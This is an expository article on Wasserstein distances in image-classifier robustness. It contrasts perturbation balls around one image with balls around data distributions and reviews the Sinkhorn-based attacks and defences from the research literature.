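# Wasserstein balls around one image and around a data distribution: two kinds of robustness

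## One distance, two things that move

The Wasserstein distance measures the least work needed to turn one arrangement of mass into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Research on robust image classifiers uses it in two ways. In one, the mass is the brightness of the pixels in a single image, and a classifier is robust if its prediction stays the same when an adversary moves a little of that brightness around. In the other, the mass is probability spread over many whole images, and robustness means staying accurate on images from a somewhat different source than the test set. The two uses share a formula and most of their vocabulary, but a proof of one kind of robustness does not automatically establish the other.

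### Adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". A network that labels ordinary photographs very accurately may still mislabel one that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. An attacker who has the network's parameters can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the network's error fastest, so the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice.

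A threat model defines "slightly" by stating precisely which changes to the input or the data an adversary may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also includes assumptions about what the adversary wants and knows, and argues that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For instance, painting the whole image black refutes a claim of robustness to any change at all. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, says that an attack's success rate is meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates from different threat models are not directly comparable.

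In practice most threat models for images are norm balls. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a picture contains every picture in which no value differs from the original by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws its models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. There are 98 models for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and 88 more for three other threat models, all of which are also norm balls.

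A norm ball treats each pixel separately. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, object that real disturbances such as blurring, distortion and small shifts do not affect pixels independently. If a photograph is shifted one pixel to the left, it looks the same to a person, but the pixel values change a lot at sharp edges. A distance based on transport accounts for where the brightness moved.

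### The transport formula

Optimal transport is the problem of turning one arrangement of mass into another at the least total cost. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, introduce it with an image from the French mathematician Gaspard Monge (1746–1818): a worker with a shovel has to rebuild a pile of sand into a pile of another shape, and would like to carry the sand as little as possible. Their other illustration lies closer to the algebra. An operator has raw material in several warehouses and must deliver set quantities to several factories, and a haulier charges a fixed price per unit for each route. The operator's smallest possible bill is

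$$W(a,b)=\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j}P_{ij}\,C_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{j}P_{ij}=a_i,\qquad \sum_{i}P_{ij}=b_j .$$

Here $a_i$ is the initial mass at place $i$, and $b_j$ is the final mass required at place $j$; the two totals are equal. The table $P$ is the transport plan. Its entry $P_{ij}$ is the mass moved from $i$ to $j$, and $P_{ii}$ is the mass that stays at $i$. The ground cost $C_{ij}$ is the cost per unit of mass moved from $i$ to $j$. The condition on the rows of $P$ accounts for all the initial mass at each place, and the condition on the columns gives each place its required final mass. Many plans usually meet both conditions, and the minimum is taken over their total costs.

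When the ground cost is a distance, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Some variants raise the distances to a power before averaging them, but the examples below use plain distances. Papers on data distributions often call the plan a coupling and write the double sum as an expected value, which is only a change of notation. The places in the formula can be pixels or whole pictures.

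### Four pixels, then four pictures

Suppose a picture has four pixels in a row, with all its brightness in the leftmost one, (1, 0, 0, 0), and moving a unit of brightness by one pixel adds 1 to the total. To reach (0, 1, 0, 0), the whole unit moves one pixel, so the plan's only nonzero entry is $P_{12}=1$ and the total is 1 × 1 = 1. This change has the largest possible ℓ∞ norm, because one pixel goes from full brightness to black.

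Changing (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1) moves one tenth of the brightness three pixels, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. No pixel changes by more than 0.1. The shifted picture is ten times as far from the original as this one in the ℓ∞ norm, but only a little over three times as far in Wasserstein distance. The two measures can also rank pictures in opposite orders. The picture (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) is closer to the original than (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1) in Wasserstein distance, at 0.2 rather than 0.3, although its pixels change by twice as much.

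For a single row, we can check such sums quickly using a fact from Levine and Feizi (2019), *Wasserstein Smoothing*: the distance equals the sum of the gaps between the two rows' running totals. The running totals of (1, 0, 0, 0) are 1, 1, 1, 1, and those of (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1) are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1. The gaps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which sum to 0.3 as before.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) turns this distance into a threat model for images and illustrates it with a six-pixel picture. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance but a large one in ℓ∞. Turning every pixel a bit greyer is a small change in ℓ∞ but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because some of the brightness has to cross half the picture. The image ball is the set of pictures that an adversary can make from one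 picture by moving its brightness while staying within some radius in Wasserstein distance. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 1% of it by ten pixels.

The places can also be whole pictures. A data set contains four pictures, A, B, C and D, each with a mass of 1/4, the probability of drawing it at random. The ground cost is a distance between pictures, such as the Euclidean distance. An adversary replaces A with an altered version at a distance of 2 and leaves the other three unchanged. The direct plan moves a mass of 1/4 over a distance of 2 and the other three masses over a distance of 0, so its cost is 0.5, the mean movement per picture. Sending A's mass to B and B's mass to the altered picture would not lower the cost, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Peyré and Cuturi prove that, in general, when two sets have the same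 number of equally weighted points, at least one of the lowest-cost plans is a one-to-one matching.

A distribution ball is the set of all data distributions whose Wasserstein distance from a given one is within the radius. With a radius of 0.5, it contains the data set in which A alone has moved by 2, and any data set in which each of the four pictures has moved by 0.5. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, and since the numbers lie between 0 and 1, no two pictures can be more than about 55 apart. A mean movement of 0.5 allows a total of 5,000, which is enough to replace 90 of the pictures with any others. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual convention of making the distance between pictures with different labels infinite, so the adversary can't change the labels.

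In the row of pixels, the amounts change at fixed places, while in the data set the places change and each amount stays at a quarter. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) gives the standard names for these descriptions, Eulerian for the first and Lagrangian for the second. It also notes that changing only the amounts often preserves convexity, which keeps a search from getting stuck at a solution that is only locally best, while moving the places usually destroys convexity.

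| | Image ball | Distribution ball |
|---|---|---|
| A point | a pixel position | a whole image with its label |
| The mass | brightness, scaled so that it totals 1 | probability; 1/n for each image in a data set of n |
| The ground cost | distance between two pixels | distance between two images, often a norm of their difference; infinite if the labels differ |
| The centre | one given image | a data distribution, in practice a data set |
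| The unit of the radius | share of the brightness times pixels travelled | average distance between an image and its altered version |
| What a guarantee covers | the label of this image, for every altered version within the radius | accuracy over the whole distribution, for every shifted distribution within the radius |

The two kinds of radius have different units (see the row on units), so their sizes can't be compared. Wong and colleagues use radii such as 0.1, meaning a tenth of the image's brightness moved by one pixel. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a radius of 8/255. Its ground cost is the largest change in any one pixel value, and the radius limits a kind of average of that cost over the data. The guarantees also differ. A proof for one image covers only that image, while a proof about accuracy over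 a distribution doesn't show which images the classifier will get wrong.

### Shared words

It is hard to tell from the terminology whether the thing being moved is an image or a data distribution. Wong and colleagues use "Wasserstein ball" for a set of images around one image, while Bai, Jiang and colleagues, in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), use it for a set of distributions around the data distribution. The word "distribution" doesn't reliably distinguish the two either. Levine and Feizi scale an image so that its brightness totals 1 and treat it as a probability distribution over pixel coordinates, so they word their theorem about altered versions of a single image as a theorem about perturbed probability distributions.

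The term "Wasserstein attack" has the same problem. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, attack classifiers of heart recordings by changing one recording at a time, using a method called WPGD. The 2025 training method of Bai and colleagues uses an attack called W-PGD, which spreads a single budget over a whole data set. PGD stands for projected gradient descent in both names. The attacker repeatedly takes a step that raises the classifier's error and then returns to the nearest allowed point. The two attacks differ in which points are allowed.

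Sinkhorn's iterative scheme gives fast approximate solutions to transport problems. Wong and colleagues adapt it to bring an altered picture back inside the image ball. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define a ball of data distributions using the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance. Distributionally robust optimization means choosing the model with the smallest worst-case average loss over such a ball. Wang, Gao and Xie warn that methods for computing the Sinkhorn distance do not carry over directly to this optimization problem.

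### Sorting the titles

The reliable test is what the rows and columns of the transport plan stand for. If they stand for positions inside one input, the paper concerns something like an image ball. The 2019 Sinkhorn attack of Wong and colleagues, the improved attacks of Hu and colleagues, and the defence of Levine and Feizi are all of this kind. So is the time-series attack, which has moments in a recording in place of pixels. A recording is a single row of numbers, so the running-total arithmetic from the four-pixel example applies to it unchanged. *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) is a borderline case. It stays within a single input, but it compares the collection of patches in an image with those in its altered version, rather than brightness at pixel positions.

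If the rows and columns stand for whole inputs, the ball is a distribution ball. Both papers by Bai and co-workers use this kind of ball, as do Kumar and colleagues and the Sinkhorn optimization of Wang and colleagues. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, continues the Sinkhorn work with algorithms that return the worst-case distribution along with the robust decision. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) also belongs to this group, as does *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), whose subtitle mentions distributional attacks. Its attack can divide the probability of one data point among several candidates, so that an image keeps part of its weight in the original form and passes the rest to an altered copy. A pixel's brightness can be split within a single picture, but splitting a whole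 image this way makes sense only as a statement about how often each version turns up.

The title of *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) is the most likely to mislead, because the method shifts an entire data set rather than attacking single inputs. It finds the shift that needs the least transport to bring some average, such as people's mean age or the mean brightness of a set of photographs, to a chosen value. Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes describe the method as complementary to attacks on individual points. For brightness, the shift that needs the least transport adds the same amount to every pixel of every picture. No image ball in the sense used here contains such a change, because a transport plan can only move brightness, not add it. The earliest definition compared pictures after scaling and so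 overlooked total brightness, a flaw that Hu and colleagues repaired.

Some of the researchers make this distinction themselves. In their review of earlier work, Wong and colleagues call the research of Sinha and colleagues (2018) on distributional robustness "relevant but orthogonal" to their own, because Sinha and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to perturb the underlying data distribution, whereas Wong and colleagues use it to perturb each example. Kumar and colleagues also separate the two. They say that their certificates concern the distance between the distributions from which the images come, unlike attacks and defences that measure the distance between an image and its perturbed version. Levine and Feizi, two of that paper's four authors, had published the defence for single images three years earlier.

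## What the ball around one image contains

### The 2019 definition

Wong and colleagues define the image ball for pictures whose pixel values are non-negative and sum to 1, and divide any other picture by its own total first. The ball of radius $r$ around a picture $x$ is then

$$\mathcal{B}(x,r)=\{\,x' : W(x,x')\le r\,\},$$

where $W$ is the transport formula with pixels as the places. In their main experiments the ground cost is the straight-line distance between two pixels, so moving brightness to the pixel next door costs 1 per unit and moving it to a diagonal neighbour costs about 1.41. A colour picture consists of a red, a green and a blue channel, each with its own grid of values, and brightness may move only within its channel. No amount of transport turns a red car blue.

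Because the image's total brightness is 1, the radius is a share of the brightness multiplied by the distance it moves in pixels. A radius of 0.1 allows 10% of the brightness to move by one pixel, or any mixture of moves with the same total, such as 5% by one pixel and another 1% by five. To save time, the attack of Wong and colleagues moves brightness only within a 5×5 square around its starting point. This narrows the search but doesn't change the ball. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) note in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* that images found under this restriction still satisfy the original definition.

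The ball is also convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two pictures in it. A picture shifted by one pixel lies at distance 1 from the original, well outside a ball of radius 0.1, but a blend of 90% original and 10% shifted copy lies inside. Wu and colleagues describe the ball as a relaxation of spatial transformations such as rotation, because a pixel's brightness may split and move in several directions at once.

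### Conversion to norms

Wong and colleagues use six pixels to contrast shifting a picture with greying it. In a row whose left half is white, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), a radius of 0.1 allows a tenth of a one-pixel shift, which gives (0.9, 1, 1, 0.1, 0, 0). If the adversary instead greys the row by darkening the white pixels and lightening the black ones, brightness has to move three pixels, so the same radius allows each pixel to change by only 1/30. In a picture 32 pixels wide with the same layout, brightness has to move 16 pixels, so each pixel can change by only 0.006, less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 from the previous section allows about five times that much greying, but only 3% of a one-pixel shift.

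Levine and Feizi prove that a transport distance of at most $r$ limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes to $2r$. Let $M$ be the brightness that leaves its pixel under the optimal plan. Each unit of it lowers one pixel and raises another, so the absolute changes sum to at most $2M$. Each unit also travels at least one pixel, so $M$ is at most the transport distance, and hence at most $r$. The bound is tight. If all the brightness sits in one pixel and half of it moves to an adjacent pixel, the distance is 0.5 and the summed change is 1.

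In the other direction, leave in place all the brightness that the two pictures have in common. What remains to be moved is half the summed change, and it travels at most $D$, the largest distance between any two pixels. Together,

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_1\;\le\; W(x,x')\;\le\;\tfrac{D}{2}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_1 .$$

The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, so $D$ is about 38. A summed change of 0.2 to one of these images can correspond to a Wasserstein distance anywhere from 0.1 to 3.8.

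Where a change falls in that range depends on how far the pixels that gain brightness lie from those that lose it. Random noise falls fairly low in the range, because the pixels that gain brightness are close to those that lose it. Lager, Mordant and Moscovich (2025), in *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images*, add independent noise to two copies of a picture, keeping the total brightness fixed and joining opposite edges of the grid to simplify the proof. Converted to pixels, their lower bound on the expected distance is exactly half the expected summed change, the minimum the inequality above allows. Their upper bound is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the picture's width and reaches about 23 at 256 pixels. For the greying example, the corresponding factor is half the width, or 128.

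These inequalities all apply to pictures scaled to a total brightness of 1. In the original pixel values, there may be no limit on how much any one pixel can change. If a picture has a total brightness of 100, one fully white pixel holds 1% of it, and moving all of that pixel's brightness to its neighbour changes the picture by a Wasserstein distance of 0.01. So a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary black out any one pixel, but not all of them together. This is also why certificates built on a separate range for each pixel fail here.

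### Dimmed images and the repaired ball

Hu and colleagues noticed that dimming a picture adds no transport distance if every picture is first scaled so that its pixels sum to 1. Dividing all the pixels by 30 leaves the scaled picture unchanged, so the dimmed picture lies inside a ball of any radius around the original. When they dimmed the MNIST test set this way, the network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist transport attacks misclassified 86% of it.

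Dividing by 30 reduces a stroke of full white, 255 on the usual scale, to 8 or 9, and a person might struggle to read the digit too. But the definition counted this as no change. Hu and colleagues also show a digit that fools the network at a third of its original brightness. The 2019 attack never found such pictures because its code scales each altered picture back to the original total. Its results therefore describe a smaller ball than the one in the paper's formula.

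The flaw appears only if the classifier's input preserves total brightness, which the distance ignores. In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) keep the scaled definition but assume that the classifier's inputs are scaled too. A picture and its dimmed copy are then the same input, so dimming cannot change the label. Such a guarantee applies to ordinary photographs only if the system scales them before classifying them.

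Hu and colleagues repair the ball by adding two conditions:

$$\mathcal{B}(x,r)=\Big\{\,x' : W(x,x')\le r,\;\; \sum_i x'_i=\sum_i x_i,\;\; 0\le x'_i\le 1\Big\}.$$

They still compute $W$ on scaled pictures, but require the altered picture to have the same total brightness as the original and every pixel to stay in the valid range. Wu and colleagues leave the pictures unscaled, define the distance only between pictures of equal total brightness, and set the budget to $r$ times that total. For greyscale pictures, the two definitions give the same set.

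As written, the repair has a gap for colour pictures. It fixes the total over all three channels but scales each channel separately when measuring distance. An adversary could therefore tint the picture by scaling the red channel up and the blue channel down by the same total amount, and the measured distance would stay at zero. Levine and Feizi avoid this by requiring each channel to keep its own total. Hu and colleagues presumably intend the same, since they too forbid movement between channels.

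### Clipping

The range condition matters because an attack can easily push a pixel's brightness above the maximum value of 1. Norm-ball attacks usually fix this by clipping, which sets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. Clipping keeps the image inside the norm ball because the original pixel lies between 0 and 1, so clipping can only bring the altered value closer to it.

Clipping a transported image removes brightness, which changes the comparison with the original across the whole image. Suppose the original row is (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 1), with a total of 2.5. The adversary moves the 0.5 one pixel to the left, which gives (1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) at a distance of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Clipping turns this into (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), with a total of 2. Under the unscaled definition, the distance to the original is now undefined, because no transport plan can match unequal totals. If we scale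 both rows to total 1, the right-hand pixel's share rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the extra 0.1 has to come from the second pixel, four pixels away. This raises the distance from 0.2 to 0.5.

Hu and colleagues found that clipping rarely mattered for the 2019 attack, whose pictures often used less than half of their budget. With stronger attacks that reach the edge of the ball, clipping put the pictures over budget by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%. Wu and colleagues measured how much brightness exceeded the pixel limit before any correction, using 100 MNIST digits and a radius of 0.5. The excess reached 3.6% of the total brightness for the 2019 attack and 15.8% for their strongest attack, which pushed one pixel to more than four times full white. MNIST is especially prone to this because so many of its pixels are already white. Both groups replace clipping with a calculation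 that enforces the transport budget and the pixel range together.

A certificate can ignore the pixel range, though this makes it less tight, because a proof that covers every image within the transport budget also covers those with valid pixel values.

### Letting the total change

Requiring equal total brightness excludes many ordinary changes, such as a shadow or a dimmer lamp. Unbalanced transport allows them by penalizing brightness that appears or vanishes. In *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Subramanyam argues that scaling images to a fixed total loses information, and replaces the two exact conditions on the transport plan with penalties for violating them. These penalties need a weight, and Lager and colleagues describe having to choose such extra parameters as a common drawback of unbalanced transport.

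What the distance measures depends on the weight, which Subramanyam sets to 0.01. The penalty for moving a unit of brightness to the next pixel is 1. If these settings are taken at face value, removing a unit from one pixel and adding it at the next carries a penalty of only about 0.02, so the plan with the smallest total penalty would move almost nothing. Subramanyam illustrates the method with a slightly rotated picture whose largest pixel change is 1 but whose distance from the original is only 0.0015, and states that the distances are not comparable with those of Wong and colleagues or Hu and colleagues.

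### Shifts, rotations and blurs

Wong and colleagues introduced the ball partly because it covers familiar changes such as translation and rotation. Whether it does so at a given radius is a matter of measurement. Hu and colleagues applied fixed changes to every picture in two test sets and averaged the transport distances:

| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5%, 10%, 20% of the width | 1.0, 2.2, 4.2 | 1.0, 2.0, 3.7 |
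| Rotation by 5°, 10°, 20° | 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.8 |
| Gaussian blur 3, 5, 7 pixels wide | 0.3, 1.0, 1.6 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.2 |

On average, all of these changes lie outside a ball of radius 0.1. The nearest is the mildest blur of an MNIST digit, at three times that radius. The transport distances grow roughly in proportion to the size of the change, so a radius of 0.1 corresponds to a rotation of about one degree on MNIST and a little over half a degree on CIFAR-10. When the shift of an MNIST digit doubles from 10% to 20% of the width, the transport distance nearly doubles too, but the Euclidean distance rises only from 8.1 to 10.3.

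A larger ball contains more of these changes. Wong and colleagues let their attack on MNIST grow to a radius of 2, which exceeds the average distance of every change in the table except the two larger shifts. On CIFAR-10 they stopped at 0.53, which is below every entry. Hu and colleagues found that training against transport attacks rarely helped against these everyday changes, except for blur on CIFAR-10. They attribute the poor results partly to the small radius that such training can defend.

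The repaired definition also excludes some of these changes at any radius. When a photograph shifts, some pixels leave the frame and new ones fill the gap. Unless the new pixels have exactly the same total brightness as the lost ones, the photograph's total brightness changes, and the shifted photograph is outside every ball around the original. The distances in the table don't show this because they are between scaled pictures. MNIST digits have black margins, so a small shift usually keeps their total brightness the same.

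The ball also contains many images that no camera movement would produce. A shift moves all the brightness in the same direction and a blur spreads it evenly outwards, but an adversary may move each pixel's brightness in a different direction. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting how much the movements in a transport plan may vary, which would bring the ball closer to natural changes. They do not develop the idea because the limit is not convex and does not fit into their optimization method.

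### Units of the radius

Papers state the size of the image ball in several ways. Some of these sizes can be converted by multiplying, but the choice of pixel distance changes the ball's shape. Levine and Feizi, like Wegel and colleagues, prove their results for city-block distance, which adds the rows and columns between two pixels and so puts a diagonal neighbour at distance 2 instead of 1.41. City-block distance is between 1 and √2 times the straight-line distance, so a proof for a city-block radius of about 0.14 covers the straight-line ball of radius 0.1. Levine and Feizi divide their certified radii by √2 before reporting them.

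| | How the size is stated | A straight-line radius of 0.1 on an MNIST digit |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | share of brightness × pixels | 0.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | the same share; the budget is the share × total brightness | 0.1, or a budget of 10 if the total is 100 |
| Hu and colleagues | in the tables of attack results, radius × number of pixels | 78 |
| Levine and Feizi | share × pixels, converted to straight-line distance | 0.1 |
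| Wegel and colleagues | share × pixels in city-block distance | 0.14, to be sure of covering it |

Colour makes the comparison less certain. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixel positions but 3,072 values, and Hu and colleagues do not say which number they multiply the radius by. An entry of 100 in their tables could therefore mean a radius of 0.098 or 0.033. They also scale each of the three colour channels to a total of 1 and add up the channel distances, while Levine and Feizi scale the three channels jointly. Moving everything by one pixel gives a distance of 3 under the first formula and 1 under the second. If the CIFAR-10 distances in the table of everyday changes follow the first formula, they are about three times too large to compare with a radius under the second. Dividing them by three would still leave the smallest at about 0.27, well above 0.1.

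The same radius also allows different amounts of change in different images, because it is a share of each image's total pixel value. Wu and colleagues attack CIFAR-10 networks at radii up to 0.005. A colour image with an average value of one half has a total of 1,536, so a radius of 0.005 allows nearly eight fully bright values to move by one pixel. In a digit with a total of 100, it allows half of one white pixel's value to move that far.

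## Finding adversarial images inside the ball

An attack on a classifier searches the image ball for an image that the classifier labels wrongly. Finding one shows that the classifier is not robust around the original image at that radius, but a failed search may have missed one. A network's accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attack. Wong and colleagues published the first attack for this ball in 2019. In 2020, two other groups showed that it had failed on many images for which adversarial versions existed.

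### Projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks use projected gradient descent, with its alternation of steps that raise the network's error and returns to the nearest allowed picture. The attacker measures the error with a loss, a number that grows as the network becomes less confident of the correct label, and chooses each step from the loss's gradient, its rate of change with each pixel. One round is

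$$x^{(t+1)}=\operatorname{proj}\big(x^{(t)}+s^{(t)}\big),\qquad \operatorname{proj}(w)=\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal B(x,r)}\lVert w-z\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $s^{(t)}$ is the step, $w$ is the picture after the step, and "nearest" refers to Euclidean distance. Suppose the original row is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the radius is 0.1. If the step leads to (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), the projection is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0).

For an ℓ∞ ball the projection needs one comparison per pixel: any value that has moved too far goes back to the limit. The image ball has no such rule, because the room left for one pixel depends on what has happened to the others. Even checking whether a picture lies in the ball means solving a transport problem. The projection has to find the new picture and its transport plan together:

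$$\min_{z,\;P\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert w-z\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=z_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}\le r .$$

One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so its transport plan has more than a million entries. A general-purpose solver could compute one projection of this size, but the attack needs a projection after every step, and Wong and colleagues allow up to 400 steps per picture.

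### Projected Sinkhorn

Their solution is to change the problem slightly. They add an entropy term, $\frac1\lambda\sum_{ij}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$, to the quantity being minimized. This sum is lower when the plan spreads each pixel's brightness over many destinations, and a larger $\lambda$ gives it less weight. With the term added, the best plan and picture have a simple form:

$$P_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j},\qquad z_j=w_j-\beta_j/\lambda .$$

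The algorithm now searches over one number $\alpha_i$ for each pixel of the original, one number $\beta_j$ for each pixel of the new picture, and a single number $\psi$, instead of a million separate entries. These are dual variables, each tied to one of the constraints. The variable $\psi$ penalizes transport, so raising it shrinks the entries for long moves more than those for short ones. The algorithm repeats three updates until the values settle.

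1. The row update sets $\alpha_i=\log x_i-\log\sum_j e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}e^{\beta_j}$. This rescales row $i$ so that it sums to $x_i$, the brightness that pixel $i$ started with. (A displayed formula in the paper omits $\log x_i$, but the algorithm listing includes it.)
2. The column update chooses $\beta_j$ so that column $j$ sums to $w_j-\beta_j/\lambda$, the new picture's value at that pixel. Because $\beta_j$ appears both inside and outside an exponential, the solution uses the Lambert W function, the inverse of $t\mapsto te^t$.
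3. The cost update compares the plan's total cost with the radius and adjusts the price by a Newton step, $\psi\leftarrow\psi+t\,\big(\sum P_{ij}C_{ij}-r\big)/\sum P_{ij}C_{ij}^2$. The price rises if the plan is over budget and falls if it is under. The algorithm halves $t$ as often as necessary to keep the price from going negative.

Each round still involves every pair of pixels, but letting brightness move only within a 5×5 square cuts the plan for a CIFAR-10 channel from 1,048,576 entries to about 25,600. The work per round then grows in proportion to the number of pixels instead of its square. The projection usually converged after 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each, for 100 images at once on one graphics card. A 3×3 square restricted the attack too much. On MNIST, an ordinary network still had 2.8% accuracy at a radius of 1.83, and a more robust one had 41%. Larger squares all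 performed about equally well.

### The 2019 results

The CIFAR-10 network in these tests was a ResNet-18, a standard design with 18 layers, which labelled 94.7% of unaltered test pictures correctly. The attack started from a radius of 0.001 and enlarged the ball by 17% every ten steps until the label changed or the steps ran out. It succeeded on 25% of the pictures at a radius of 0.01, and at 0.1 the network's accuracy was 3%. On the MNIST network, the attack needed a larger radius, succeeding half the time at 0.5 and on 94% of the digits at 1. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification, which weakens many norm-ball attacks on MNIST, barely helped.

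Wong and colleagues then tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked versions of its training images. They used a shorter attack of 50 steps and let the radius grow from 0.01 to as much as 0.38, so that the network would not be robust up to one radius and fail just beyond it. Accuracy at radius 0.1 rose from 3% to 76%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell to 80.7%. A smaller network with proven robustness in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 had never trained on transported images, yet its accuracy fell only from 66% to 61% under attack.

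### Why the first attack was weak

The entropy term makes the projection fast, but it also wastes some of the transport budget. For example, a plan for the two-pixel picture (0.5, 0.5) might send 0.2 from the left pixel to the right and 0.1 back. This uses 0.3 of the budget, although 0.1 would be enough to produce the same new picture, (0.4, 0.6). The entropy term favours such plans because they spread brightness around. The result always stays inside the ball, as Wong and colleagues point out, but it can lie far from the edge the attacker wanted to reach.

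Wu and colleagues measured the error of Projected Sinkhorn on two random pictures of 20 by 20 pixels, 0.797 apart. They projected one onto the ball of radius 0.5 around the other, so the correct answer lies exactly at distance 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn returned pictures at 0.267, 0.402 and 0.437 as they reduced the weight of the entropy term. They also tried a ball of radius 1, which already contained the picture. The projection should have left it at 0.797 but moved it inwards, to between 0.356 and 0.555.

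The entropy could not be reduced further, because the number of rounds had already risen from 28 to 205 in the test at radius 0.5, and the calculation broke down numerically at the next setting. The problem also gets worse for large images, because the entropy term can grow with the logarithm of the number of pixels while the distance term may be close to zero.

An attack repeats this error at every step. If the steps are small, each projection pulls the picture back towards the original by about as much as the last step moved it away. On 100 MNIST digits with a permitted radius of 0.5, the attack's pictures ended up at an average distance of only 0.11 from the originals.

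### Constrained Sinkhorn

Hu and colleagues kept the entropy term but changed the constraints and the steps. Their projection enforces the pixel range of the repaired ball, so it needs no clipping afterwards. In scaled pictures, full white is 1 divided by the picture's total brightness, and the new constraint keeps every $z_j$ at or below this cap. This constraint adds another dual variable per pixel, $\phi_j$, which is zero unless $z_j$ reaches the cap. The projected picture becomes $z_j=w_j-(\beta_j+\phi_j)/\lambda$. The algorithm stops only when the plan is less than 1% over budget and the total brightness is within 1% of the correct value.

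The extra constraint raised the time for an attack on the MNIST test set from 34 minutes to 78. Starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous one reduced the time to 38 minutes. The constraint alone made the attack slightly weaker, as expected with a smaller ball, and the average radius needed to fool an ordinary network rose from 0.443 to 0.460. A different choice of step then reduced the radius to 0.135.

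The 2019 attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes every pixel by the same amount, however little the pixel matters. Hu and colleagues change each pixel in proportion to its gradient. They also take larger steps, which may alter a single pixel by up to 6% of the picture's total brightness. They tested both changes on the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist transport attacks. On MNIST at a radius of about 0.26, the original attack left 91% accuracy, larger steps alone left 69%, and both changes together left 8%. On CIFAR-10, at the table entry of 200, the figures were 81%, 23% and 9%. The benefit of larger steps fits Wu and colleagues' observation that the entropy term does less harm when the picture to be projected lies far outside the ball.

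The 76% accuracy from 2019 reflected a weak attack. At an entry of 100, which corresponds to a CIFAR-10 radius of at most 0.098, the new attack reduced the same trained network's accuracy to 20%. The old attack left it at 82%, about the same as on unaltered pictures.

### Exact projection and Frank–Wolfe

Wu and colleagues removed the source of the error by searching over transport plans instead of pictures. Each plan determines a picture, because the new value of each pixel is the sum of one of the plan's columns. The attacker can therefore look for the plan that raises the loss most, while keeping each row's sum equal to the original pixel's brightness and the total transport cost within the budget.

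After a gradient step, the attacker has a table $G$ that usually breaks both conditions, and needs the nearest plan that meets them. Wu and colleagues first tried a standard method that projects onto each condition in turn, but it converged slowly. Their faster method, dual projection, puts a penalty $\psi$ on transport, as in the theory of distribution balls. With $\psi$ fixed, the algorithm can handle each row separately. It subtracts $\psi C_{ij}$ from each entry of $G$, then replaces each row with the nearest row of non-negative numbers that has the right sum, which takes little more than sorting the row. It then raises $\psi$ if the resulting plan is over the transport budget and lowers it if the plan is under.

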